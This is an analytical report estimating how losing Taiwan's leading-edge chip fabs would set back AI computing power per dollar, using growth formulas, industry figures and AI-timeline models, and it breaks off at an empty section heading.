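# What losing Taiwan's leading-edge chip fabs would cost in computing power per dollar

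## Chip processes, Taiwan's share and the price of computing power

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including nearly all of those that train and run artificial intelligence. A single company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), does this work, mostly in factories on the island. If a war or blockade cut off supply from those factories, AI chip designers would have to turn to the next best manufacturers: Samsung, Intel, and TSMC's plants abroad. Their chips would probably do less computing per dollar. Estimates of how far this would set back the long rise in computing power per dollar range from about one year to a decade or more.

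### How an AI chip gets made

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that usually measure 300 millimetres across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away material where the pattern leaves gaps. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. Another plant then cuts the wafer into separate dies, tests them and packages the good ones. The fraction of dies that work, called the yield, strongly affects the cost of each good die, because a wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work.

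Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC is by far the largest foundry, with 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026). Samsung was second, with 5.9% in the previous quarter, according to figures from another research firm, TrendForce, that Focus Taiwan reported.

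A process node is a generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. The foundry gives its customer a design kit for one process, and the customer lays out the chip to fit it, so a finished design can't move to another foundry's fab without being reworked. IAPS estimates that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, so even a customer with a willing second foundry would face a long wait.

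The finished product contains several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculating and depends most directly on the process node. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it. HBM is now the most expensive component and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the pieces into one unit using a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS.

### What a node name means, and what a newer node brings

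Foundries sell their manufacturing processes, or nodes, under names such as N3 or 18A, and people in the industry speak loosely of "3nm" and "2nm" chips. The number once referred to a real dimension of the transistor, but it no longer measures any physical length, and each company picks its own. Intel renamed an improved version of its 10nm process "Intel 7", but Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* points out that the US Semiconductor Industry Association apparently still counted it as 10nm. TSMC counts its 4nm variants as part of its 5nm generation.

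Specialists who track fabs disagree about process labels. When the OECD compared sources on Samsung, the company's website listed logic processes at 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8nm, among others. Of those five, one industry database listed only 3 and 8nm, and a second listed only 3 and 5nm. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had "2nm" devices on the market in early 2026, before TSMC, but with labels this inconsistent, that order is poor evidence that either company leads.

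A newer node fits more transistors in the same area, which allows more arithmetic units on the die. It also offers some mix of higher speed and lower power. Lower power matters because an AI chip at full load already draws around 1,000 watts, and the owner has to supply that electricity and remove the heat.

However, IAPS notes that the fixed cost of processing a wafer rises with more advanced processes. A new process also lowers the foundry's margin at first. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin to growing shipments of 2nm chips.

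As a hypothetical example of how these effects combine, suppose a new node fits 50% more transistors on a wafer that costs 30% more. Each transistor then costs 1.3/1.5, or about 87%, of what it did before. If yield is 70% on the new node and 80% on the old one, the cost of a *working* transistor is 0.87 × 80/70, or about 99% of the old figure, so almost none of the saving remains. The buyer would still get the gains in speed and power. It is therefore hard to judge a rival's process by its name without also knowing its yield and wafer price.

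### Where AI chips come from in late 2026

Nearly all AI chips pass through TSMC, whoever designs them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The main exception is Huawei. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, and its Ascend chips, about 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain. Samsung also has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip, according to a SemiWiki post.

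AI chips have not usually been the first products on a new node. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up the bulk of AI chip spending by the end of 2025, belong to TSMC's 5nm generation, as do AMD's MI300 chips, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. At that time, 3nm went to customers such as Apple and MediaTek, mostly for phones. But by the second quarter of 2026, demand for AI servers was filling TSMC's 3nm lines as well as its 5nm ones, Focus Taiwan reported. In that quarter, 3nm brought in 30% of wafer revenue, 5nm 33%, and 2nm, which was just starting, 3% (TSMC, 2026). The 2nm process, N2, is in mass production, and TVBS News reports that its fabs are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan.

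This lag affects how far AI would fall. A chip that would have used 3nm would lose access to 3nm, and the quality of the best 2nm process does not matter until AI designs use it.

Taiwan's share of leading-edge output depends heavily on what counts as leading edge. The usual figure is about 90%, which Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* gives as the share of the most advanced logic chips physically made in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the island's share of advanced-node capacity above 90%. Wider definitions give lower shares. The SIA credited Taiwan with 69% of logic production below 10nm in 2022, and South Korea with the other 31%. TrendForce's figures for 2023, reported in Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*, give Taiwan 68% of capacity at 16/14nm and better, but nearly 80% for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light. The narrow definition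 is the relevant one for AI chips, since nobody builds a competitive AI chip at 14nm, so 90% is a fair working figure.

Taiwan's share should shrink, though slowly for the most advanced chips. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce, using its broad definition, expects the share to fall to about 55% by 2030. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to have about 85% of production below 5nm in 2030 and 80% in 2036, with the United States making up the rest. A 3nm fab in Japan would add only a percentage point or two to the overseas share. The ministry has an interest in a high number, but government policy is consistent with its forecast. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that after TSMC announced a further $100 billion of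 investment in the United States in July 2026, the government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home.

### Computing power per dollar

Price-performance is computing speed divided by the price of the hardware. The usual unit is floating-point operations per second per dollar (FLOP/s per dollar), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Price-performance has risen roughly exponentially for decades, so people describe it by its doubling time.

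Epoch AI measured the historical trend in 2022. Its researchers merged two older datasets into a list of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip from which most AI chips descend, with release dates from 2006 to 2021. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of FLOP/s per dollar. Every model counted once, however many units it sold. In 2026 Epoch AI took a different route and asked what the average dollar spent on AI chips actually bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

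performance per dollar = (sum of performance × units sold) ÷ (sum of price × units sold)

Here a chip that sells in the millions weighs far more than one that hardly sells.

| Chips in the sample | Period | Doubling time in years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| 26 GPUs common in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
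| 57 GPUs with the best price-performance of their month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 49% |

The ranges are 95% intervals for the GPU study and a 90% interval for the last row. The growth rates in the first three rows follow from the doubling times.

The two studies in the table measure different things, so the drop from 2.5 years to 1.7 doesn't establish that progress sped up, though it may have. The older study uses 32-bit arithmetic, which AI has largely stopped using. The newer one multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so that a chip gets no credit just for working with shorter numbers, and it corrects prices for inflation. It also covers only twelve quarters. Growth was nearly flat until mid-2024, at 6% a year, and then price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched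 to Blackwell. A trend line through one such changeover could easily look different after the next. The slow end of the newer study's range, 2.3 years, also falls inside the older study's range for GPUs in general. Epoch AI's overview, updated in November 2026, still gives 2.5 years as the rough pace across chip generations since the early 2010s.

The quicker pace among machine-learning GPUs may not reflect faster progress in the hardware, according to the 2022 study. The difference from the full sample was not statistically significant, and laboratories may simply have begun to buy better GPUs. The study's final estimate was a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

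Both trends use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads fall short of those by varying amounts. Real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a new index that accounts for both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If its memory stayed the same, a chip made on a less advanced process might lose less on such an index than in FLOP/s.

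### Worse chips and scarce chips

A chip's performance per dollar can rise even when the chip itself doesn't change. In Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, the price of Nvidia's H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which, combined with inflation, raised its performance per dollar by a quarter. The analysis also overstates the performance per dollar of Google's and Amazon's chips relative to Nvidia's, because it counts what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit.

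That profit is large. Buyers spent roughly $196 billion on the chips in the sample in 2025, based on the sum of the quarterly figures. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the cost of the components in AI chips from four large designers at about $53 billion that year. The two groups of chips do not match exactly, but the cost of making the chips was clearly less than half of their price, and the rest of the price can rise quickly when buyers compete for too few chips.

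Losing Taiwan's fabs would therefore reduce computing power per dollar in two ways. Designers would have to make their chips on a worse process, and buyers would bid up the price of the remaining fabs' output, which could not come close to meeting demand. Leading-edge capacity was already short in 2026, even with every Taiwanese fab running, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC had raised its wafer prices by more than 5%.

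The scarcity price would come first and might well have a larger effect than the technical setback for some time. It would ease as new fabs opened, which would take years according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* The technical setback would last until another manufacturer matched the processes Taiwan would have had by then. It is easier to estimate because it depends on how good the other processes are, while the scarcity price depends on the course of a war, stockpiles and how governments ration chips. The following chapters deal with the technical setback, meaning how much computing power a dollar would buy if there were enough fabs to meet demand but they all used less advanced processes.

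In a public list of questions about AI, forecasters have asked how much lower the FLOP per dollar available for AI training would be one, two, five and ten years after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025, 2028 or 2032 than in a world without the invasion. Everyone would very likely lose the use of the fabs in an invasion, since CFR argues that China could not run them without American and allied equipment. The question does not separate the effect of a chip shortage from the effect of relying on the remaining chip processes. The shortage would probably account for most of the gap after one or two years, and the quality of the remaining processes would begin to dominate after five and ten years.

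## How a step down in process converts into years lost

### From a factor to a number of years

If price-performance P grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

log P(t) = a + g·t

Here t is time in years, a is the starting level and g is the growth rate in natural logarithms. Epoch AI measured growth of 49% a year for recent AI chips, so g is ln(1.49), or about 0.40. For the older trend, a doubling every 2.5 years, g is 0.28.

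Suppose that a dollar suddenly buys only 1/d as much computing speed as before, and that growth then continues at the old rate. This is a level drop: the line falls by ln(d) and keeps its slope. To find the number of years lost, L, set the lowered line equal to the old line L years earlier:

a + g·t − ln(d) = a + g·(t − L)

L = ln(d) / g

If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, recovering from a fall by a factor of 1.3 takes about 0.7 years, a factor of 2 takes 1.7 years and a factor of 4 takes 3.5 years. If it doubles every 2.5 years, recovering from the same falls takes 0.9, 2.5 and 5 years. Recovering from a halving always takes one doubling time, so the same fall sets the industry back further when progress is slower.

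The choice of trend therefore changes the answer by almost half. A comparison over a longer period than Epoch AI's twelve quarters supports the faster rate. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so Epoch AI puts the gain per dollar at about 37-fold. Over nine years, that also comes to 49% a year. Two chips from one company are weak evidence, but they make it less likely that the recent rate is due only to the switch to Blackwell.

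An average rate is also a poor guide to any single year, so the formula works better over the next ten years than over the next twelve months. Price-performance was rising at 6% a year before mid-2024, and at that rate the industry would have needed four and a half years to regain a factor of 1.3. At the rate of the surge that followed, it would have needed less than five months.

### A foundry that is two years behind

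Growth in price-performance has two parts:

g = g_p + g_r

Of the total g, g_p comes from better process nodes and the remainder, g_r, comes from design, packaging, memory and pricing. The process share is g_p/g.

Now let the best fallback foundry be K years behind, meaning that its best process matches what Taiwan's fabs offered K years earlier. A designer who moves there gives up K years of process improvement but keeps the progress in everything else. So ln(d) is g_p·K, and the loss in years is:

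L = (g_p / g)·K

With a two-year process lag (K = 2) and a process share of one third, the loss is two thirds of a year, or eight months. At 49% growth a year, price-performance falls by a factor of 1.3. At the slower trend the factor is 1.2, but the loss is still eight months because the growth rate cancels out. Counting a two-year process lag as two lost years means assuming a process share of 100%. One third is a round number chosen for the example, and a later chapter examines the actual share.

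The formula leaves out differences in yield and wafer price. If these make each finished chip c times as expensive, then:

L = (g_p·K + ln(c)) / g

A 20% higher chip price would add about half a year to the original eight months, at the recent growth rate. The logic die is only part of the chip's cost, so the die's cost would have to rise by much more than 20% to have this effect.

Growth from better processes and growth from better design aren't fully independent. Designers need more transistors to add arithmetic units, so some of the progress credited to design would not have happened on an old process. To that extent, a simple accounting of the sources of growth understates the process share. Measuring K at the leading edge, which AI chips usually trail, could instead overstate the loss. But the usual reasons for waiting to use a new node, such as low early yields, would also apply at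 the fallback foundry.

### Three paths after the first step

How the initial loss, L₀, changes in later years depends on how fast the fallback foundries improve compared with how fast Taiwan's fabs would have.

If the fallback foundries keep the same pace and stay two years behind, the slope of price-performance does not change and the lag stays at L₀. If they improve more slowly, price-performance grows at a lower rate g', and the lag widens:

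L(t) = L₀ + (1 − g'/g)·t

If the new slope is two thirds of the old one, for example, the lag grows by a third of a year every year. This would happen if process improvement stopped completely and the process share was one third. In the last case, the fallback foundries catch up. If they close the process gap by c years each year, the lag is (g_p/g)·(K − c·t) until it reaches zero.

The table uses the same example as before, with a fallback foundry two years behind and a process share of one third. The lags are in years of price-performance.

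| Path | Lag after t years | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same slope | L₀ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lower slope: process improves at half the old rate | L₀ + t/6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Lower slope: process stops improving | L₀ + t/3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Catch-up: gap closes by three months a year | (2 − t/4)/3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

After one year the four rows are within about five months of each other, so it would be hard to tell from early chip prices which path the industry was on. After ten years they are four years apart. Even this modest pace of catching up requires the fallback foundries to make, in every four years, the progress Taiwan's fabs would have made in five. If the slope falls for a while and then recovers, the lag stops growing but remains.

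The table's columns show the lag in price-performance on a given date. The delay in reaching a given level of price-performance is longer, because the lag keeps growing in the meantime. If process improvement stops, a level that would have taken ten years to reach takes sixteen, a delay of six years compared with the four in the table's last column.

### A pause while designers move

All of this assumes that designers can switch foundries at once. In January 2026 an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, whether the company should worry about competition from Intel. Wei replied that it takes two or three years to make full use of an advanced technology, and another one or two to ramp up production once the customer has approved a product, according to the transcript of the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Tom's Hardware interprets the first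 two or three years as the time customers need to learn to design a complex chip on a new process and to work with the chipmaker to adjust the design and the process to each other.

That adds up to three to five years, but Wei was explaining why customers would not leave TSMC quickly and had every reason to stress the difficulty. Companies that had lost their main supplier would also work faster and accept less polished chips than companies that only wanted a second supplier. But they would all be switching at once and would need help from the same few engineers at Samsung and Intel. A pause of one to three years before the first competitive designs appear seems a reasonable guess.

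If the chips on sale do not improve during the pause, the lag grows by a full year every year. After three years, price-performance would be below its old trend by a factor of 3.3, far more than the 1.3 that the worse process accounts for. How much of this is permanent depends on what the designers do in the meantime. If they keep improving their architecture, memory and packaging, the first chips from the new foundry will contain all of that work, and the lag will fall back to eight months. If moving the designs takes up all their time, they lose m years of other progress as well:

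L = (g_p·K + g_r·m) / g

With a three-year pause, the loss is 2.7 years, and it stays there if growth then resumes at the old rate. The actual loss would probably fall between the two cases, since memory makers, at least, would not need to move any chip designs.

### Years of price-performance and years of delay to AI

AI developers have increased their computing power much faster than chip price-performance has improved, mainly by spending more. Losing a year of price-performance improvement therefore sets them back by much less than a year.

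According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (last updated in November 2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the remaining growth roughly matches the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in performance per dollar accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in computing.

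If a dollar buys half as much computing and budgets stay the same, training runs are half as large as they would have been. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers make up that factor of two in ln(2)/ln(5) years, or about five months. At fourfold growth, they need six months. At the rate that price-performance improves, the same halving takes 1.7 years to make up. In general, if computing grows by a factor of G each year, a drop by a factor of d causes a delay of ln(d)/ln(G) years.

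| Growth in computing per year | Delay from a fall by 1.3 | From a fall by 2 | From a fall by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×, as in frontier training runs since 2020 | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2.5×, as in the total capacity of new AI chips since 2024 | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1.49×, with no growth in spending | 8 months | 21 months | 42 months |

The first row describes recent years well but can't stay accurate for long. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, they would be more than 250,000 times higher in ten years. Longer training runs have contributed about 1.4-fold a year to the growth in training compute, but Epoch AI expects that contribution to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Without it, compute would grow closer to 3.6-fold a year, and halving computing power per dollar would cause a delay of six or seven months.

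The second row becomes relevant once the leading developers already own a large part of the world's AI chips. So far they have grown faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks this could end within a few years, and that a faster build-out would then require dramatic economic changes, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before they fund the next one. Losing Taiwan's fabs in the 2030s would therefore probably cause a longer delay per unit of lost price-performance than losing them today, even if the technical gap were the same.

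The conversion also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review of an older AI forecast, cites figures in which computing for training grew 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms made each unit of it 3.0 times as useful each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, halving computing per dollar would set effective compute back only three and a half months. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also require chips.

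Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this into account. They forecast the time horizon of AI agents: the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and A improves according to the compute E that goes into experiments:

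dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E, so the growth of the time horizon becomes proportional to the growth of computing, and halves if the growth of computing halves.

These equations also apply to a level drop. With half as much computing, researchers run smaller experiments, so algorithms gradually fall behind too. If λ/β is about 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues quote, effective compute ends up almost four times lower than it would have been. But effective compute also grows faster than raw computing by the same exponent, so the delay from a halving is still ln(2)/ln(5) years, or five months. Treating algorithmic progress as a separate source of growth that would continue undisturbed therefore understates the loss.

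Slower improvement in price-performance has a modest effect here too, at least while spending is growing quickly. If process improvement stopped and price-performance grew a third more slowly, computing for training would grow 4.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. In this model, the time horizon would double every 7.6 months rather than every seven. The difference adds up over time, however, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 study behind the time-horizon data, notes that distant forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on any constant factor.

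The evidence for proportional growth is only suggestive. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. Their theory also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will soon improve algorithms quickly without more chips. If that happens, worse hardware will delay AI by less than the theory implies.

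In their main forecast, slower growth in spending causes a much longer delay than a one-time drop in its level can. Under OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, agents reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate, so slower spending growth accounts for all four years. Losing Taiwan's fabs would lengthen this delay, and by more than it would in a period of rapid growth.

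### Hardware prices in models of AI timelines

Forecasters who build models of when advanced AI will arrive often enter the price of hardware as a pair of numbers. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, partly by comparison with the human brain. The model then works out in which year someone could afford that much:

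affordable computing = spending × FLOP per dollar

Computing power per dollar here means total operations per dollar over the life of the hardware, not operations per second. Cotra assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, with the price of computing halving every 2.5 years. A one-time drop in FLOP per dollar would change the starting value, while a change in the rate of improvement would affect the halving time.

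If losing Taiwan halved price-performance at the start, the model's starting value would be 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra assumed that spending would double about every two years and that better algorithms would halve the computing required every 2 to 3.5 years. Together with cheaper hardware, these trends would make up for the loss in nine or ten months. If the loss instead stopped process improvement, and that had supplied a third of the growth in price-performance, the cost of computing would halve every 3.75 years instead of every 2.5. By 2050, FLOP per dollar would have risen about 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Over 25 years, slowing growth by a third would thus do about five times as much damage as halving the starting level.

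The starting level was already very uncertain. In 2022 Cotra raised it almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, partly because the first figure used the rental price of an ageing chip and large companies pay less. A fall by a factor of 1.3 is small compared with that correction, but it still matters when comparing a world with Taiwan's fabs to one without them, because an error in the starting level affects both worlds equally.

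In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model with values from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, gave a somewhat higher starting value for FLOP per dollar than Cotra but expected the price of computing to halve only every 4.1 years. With the tournament's full set of inputs, the model's probability that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. Most of the difference came from the slower fall in hardware prices and slower growth in spending.

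One forecasting team's summary listed the risk that "war, especially over Taiwan, could raise prices and/or slow advancement", which covers both a drop in computing power per dollar and a slower rate of improvement. Another comment suggested that moving chip manufacturing to the United States could take decades. These forecasts deserve limited weight because many participants took their price data from an outdated Wikipedia article, and according to one summary, five of its team's eight forecasters used faulty data.

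A later model by Epoch AI has the same structure but treats a chip's lifetime differently. In this model, transformative AI arrives when the product of algorithmic progress, investment and FLOP per dollar exceeds a required amount. The model calculates FLOP per dollar by multiplying a chip's speed by the time its owner keeps it, which is 1.2/(r + 0.1) years when chip speed is growing at a yearly rate r. Owners replace chips after about three years if r is 30%, but after twelve years if chip speed stops growing.

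Keeping chips longer would partly offset slower growth in computing power per dollar. If growth in FLOP/s per dollar fell from 49% to 30% a year, owners would keep their chips for about three years instead of two, so each dollar would buy almost 50% more operations over a chip's life. At first, that one-time gain would outweigh a one-time 1.3-fold drop in FLOP/s per dollar, but the slower growth would eventually overtake it. The assumption about when owners replace chips is rough, and older chips use more electricity for the same work. Still, a forecast in FLOP per dollar should show a smaller early loss than one in FLOP/s per dollar.

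Both models take the hardware trend as an input, so the user has to decide how losing Taiwan would change it. Tom Davidson's more elaborate model calculates hardware progress from investment and research, so the trend after the loss would be an output, and heavy spending on new fabs by governments and companies could steepen it. A single halving time can't represent such a recovery. Astral Codex Ten quotes a related criticism by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who says Cotra's model treats the halving time as one fixed value instead of a distribution that changes over time. A forecaster who expects a pause, several slow years and then a catch-up would need a separate rate for each period.

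## The case for a setback of one to five years

Two arguments for a setback of a few years came up in a 2023 exchange about a forecast of advanced AI. One is that Samsung and Intel are close behind TSMC, so chip designers who switched to them would lose only a generation or two of process technology. The other is that switching would itself take several years, however good the new process was.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they call transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sanders, an applied physicist, had advised semiconductor companies on research and supply chains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan the most likely way for war to delay transformative AGI, because TSMC made all the advanced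 AI chips of the time, including Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100.

### Rivals one or two generations behind

A critic thought the paper gave TSMC too much weight. The critic had the impression that Samsung was only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and that Nvidia had been using Samsung for its best GPUs a year earlier. Nvidia did use Samsung for its gaming GPUs, but not for the A100, its data-centre chip.

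In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason cite work from 2022 and similarly put the United States one or two generations behind Taiwan, "if not more". TSMC's new generations have come two to three years apart, so the process lag would be two to three years for one generation and four to six for two.

Counting generations by name can exaggerate Intel's lag. According to *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (Wong and Plummer, 2023), Intel's 10nm process was roughly equivalent to TSMC's and Samsung's 7nm processes, and its 7nm process to their 5nm ones. Mistaking "Intel 7", the renamed 10nm process, for Intel's 7nm process would understate the lag by a full generation.

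The gap matters less than it seems because AI chips have usually trailed TSMC's newest process, so a foundry one generation behind may already offer the process they use, although that lag shrank in 2026. Chip designers also have some contact with the alternatives already. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's annual report names Samsung as a foundry alongside TSMC. TechSpot describes the US government's 10% stake in Intel, Nvidia's investment in the company and Apple's engineering work with it as a way to keep an American alternative viable in case Taiwan is cut off.

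### What "20 months to catch up" could mean

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an unnamed report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up to TSMC. The figure does not come from Yadav and Reason, who give the gap only in generations. The post does not explain how the report reached its estimate or what counts as catching up, and it calls its own thoughts on the subject mostly speculation.

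Without a definition, 20 months could mean several things:

- **The present lag.** Rivals' best process matches what TSMC had 20 months ago. With a process share of one third, this costs about seven months of price-performance, and the loss lasts as long as the lag does.
- **The time to match TSMC's last process.** Rivals need 20 months to reach the level at which Taiwan's fabs stopped. Those fabs would have moved on by 20 months in the meantime, so the loss at that point is again about seven months.
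- **The time to close the gap completely.** Rivals reach the level Taiwan's fabs would have had by then, and the loss disappears. If they started two years behind, they would have to make 44 months of progress in 20.
- **The time to replace TSMC's output.** This concerns the shortage of chips and not their quality.

Research on how foundries compete makes the second meaning more plausible than the third. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, estimated a model of the industry from the history of each firm's process upgrades. Trailing firms pay only 22% of the leader's unit cost of research and development, because knowledge spreads from the leader. But they nearly always advance one step at a time, and firms far behind struggle to catch up. A rival could therefore reach TSMC's last process fairly cheaply, but would then have nobody ahead to learn from.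 Tom's Hardware reported that one Taiwanese research firm expected TSMC, if still operating, to stay ahead until at least 2032.

Replacing TSMC's output in 20 months is hardly possible. An advanced fab takes three to five years to become operational, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. The post gives no method for its figure, so it adds little to the critic's rough count of generations.

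### Six steps from TSMC to Samsung

In their reply to the critic, the paper's two authors agreed that transformative AI was feasible without TSMC, but expected the loss to delay it by "a handful of years". They listed six things that would take time, but did not say how long each would take. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | What buyers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia bids for Samsung's capacity | Months | Volume |
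| Samsung finds out which existing contracts it can leave | Months | Volume |
| Engineers adapt the chip to Samsung's design rules | 1–3 years | Technical progress |
| Samsung makes the masks and starts production | Months | Technical progress |
| Engineers solve early manufacturing and yield problems | 1–2 years | Both |
| Foundries build new fabs to replace TSMC's volume | 3–5 years | Volume |

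The reply argued that Nvidia would probably lose a bidding war with Apple, which made about $10 billion in profit a month and would lose that profit without chips. This argument is less convincing now because buyers in 2025 paid about $12 billion a month more for AI chips than the components cost, so AI chip designers could afford to bid at least as aggressively as Apple.

Another scenario in the reply is set in 2035, when Nvidia already dominates production at both TSMC and Samsung. Nvidia could not make up for losing TSMC by moving to Samsung, because it would already be using Samsung's capacity. It would lose more volume than in 2023, but the technical setback would be smaller, because Nvidia would already have designs that Samsung could make.

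Samsung has promised capacity to other customers, such as Tesla. Breaking those contracts would shift chips from those customers to AI companies but would not change the total supply.

CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* notes that logic chips from one manufacturer cannot directly replace another's in a shortage. Each foundry has its own design rules, which set the shapes and spacings that its process can print reliably. To move a chip to another foundry, engineers can keep its architecture and software but have to redo much of the physical layout and test it again.

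Designing a 5nm chip costs roughly $500–600 million, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. That includes architecture and software, so adapting an existing chip should cost less. Nvidia could easily afford it, but engineers and time would be in short supply. IAPS estimates that a new design takes a year or longer, which is a reasonable minimum for a competitive chip. TSMC's chief executive said that making full use of a new process takes two to three years, which is closer to a maximum. The table counts this design step as a technical loss because it pauses progress.

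**Masks and first production.** Samsung needs a new set of masks for each design before it can process the first wafers. Making the masks and processing those wafers should take months, but a mistake in the design can require repeating both steps.

Low early yield makes chips scarcer and more expensive. If yield starts at half its eventual level, each working die costs twice as much. If the die is normally a fifth of the chip's total cost, the chip becomes 20% more expensive, which sets price-performance back by about half a year. Most of this loss disappears as yield improves.

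A new fab takes three to five years to build if workers, materials and equipment are available, and it can cost more than $20 billion. A report covered by the Taipei Times (2023) named South Korea and Japan as the obvious places to replace Taiwan's advanced production, but said that doing so would take years and massive investment.

TSMC's experience abroad suggests that a finished fab may not perform well at first. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* recounts that WaferTech, its early US venture, took four years to reach normal operations, and even then its profit margin on identical products was 20–25% lower than in Taiwan. Higher costs like these would lower price-performance a little even after the shortage ended.

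The steps overlap, since companies could start building fabs while engineers reworked the chips. The total is therefore closer to the three to five years needed for the fabs than to the sum of all six steps, which supports the estimate that the disruption would last "a handful of years". But the list omits advanced packaging. Nvidia would need somewhere other than TSMC's Taiwanese plants to join the logic dies to their memory, and a delay there would hold up finished chips even if Samsung could make the dies.

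More importantly for price-performance, the list omits the drop in process quality. All six steps would still be necessary if Samsung's process were as good as TSMC's. The critic and the reply could both be right, because the critic was estimating how much worse the alternative processes were, while the reply was estimating how long it would take to move to them.

### War as a 70% factor

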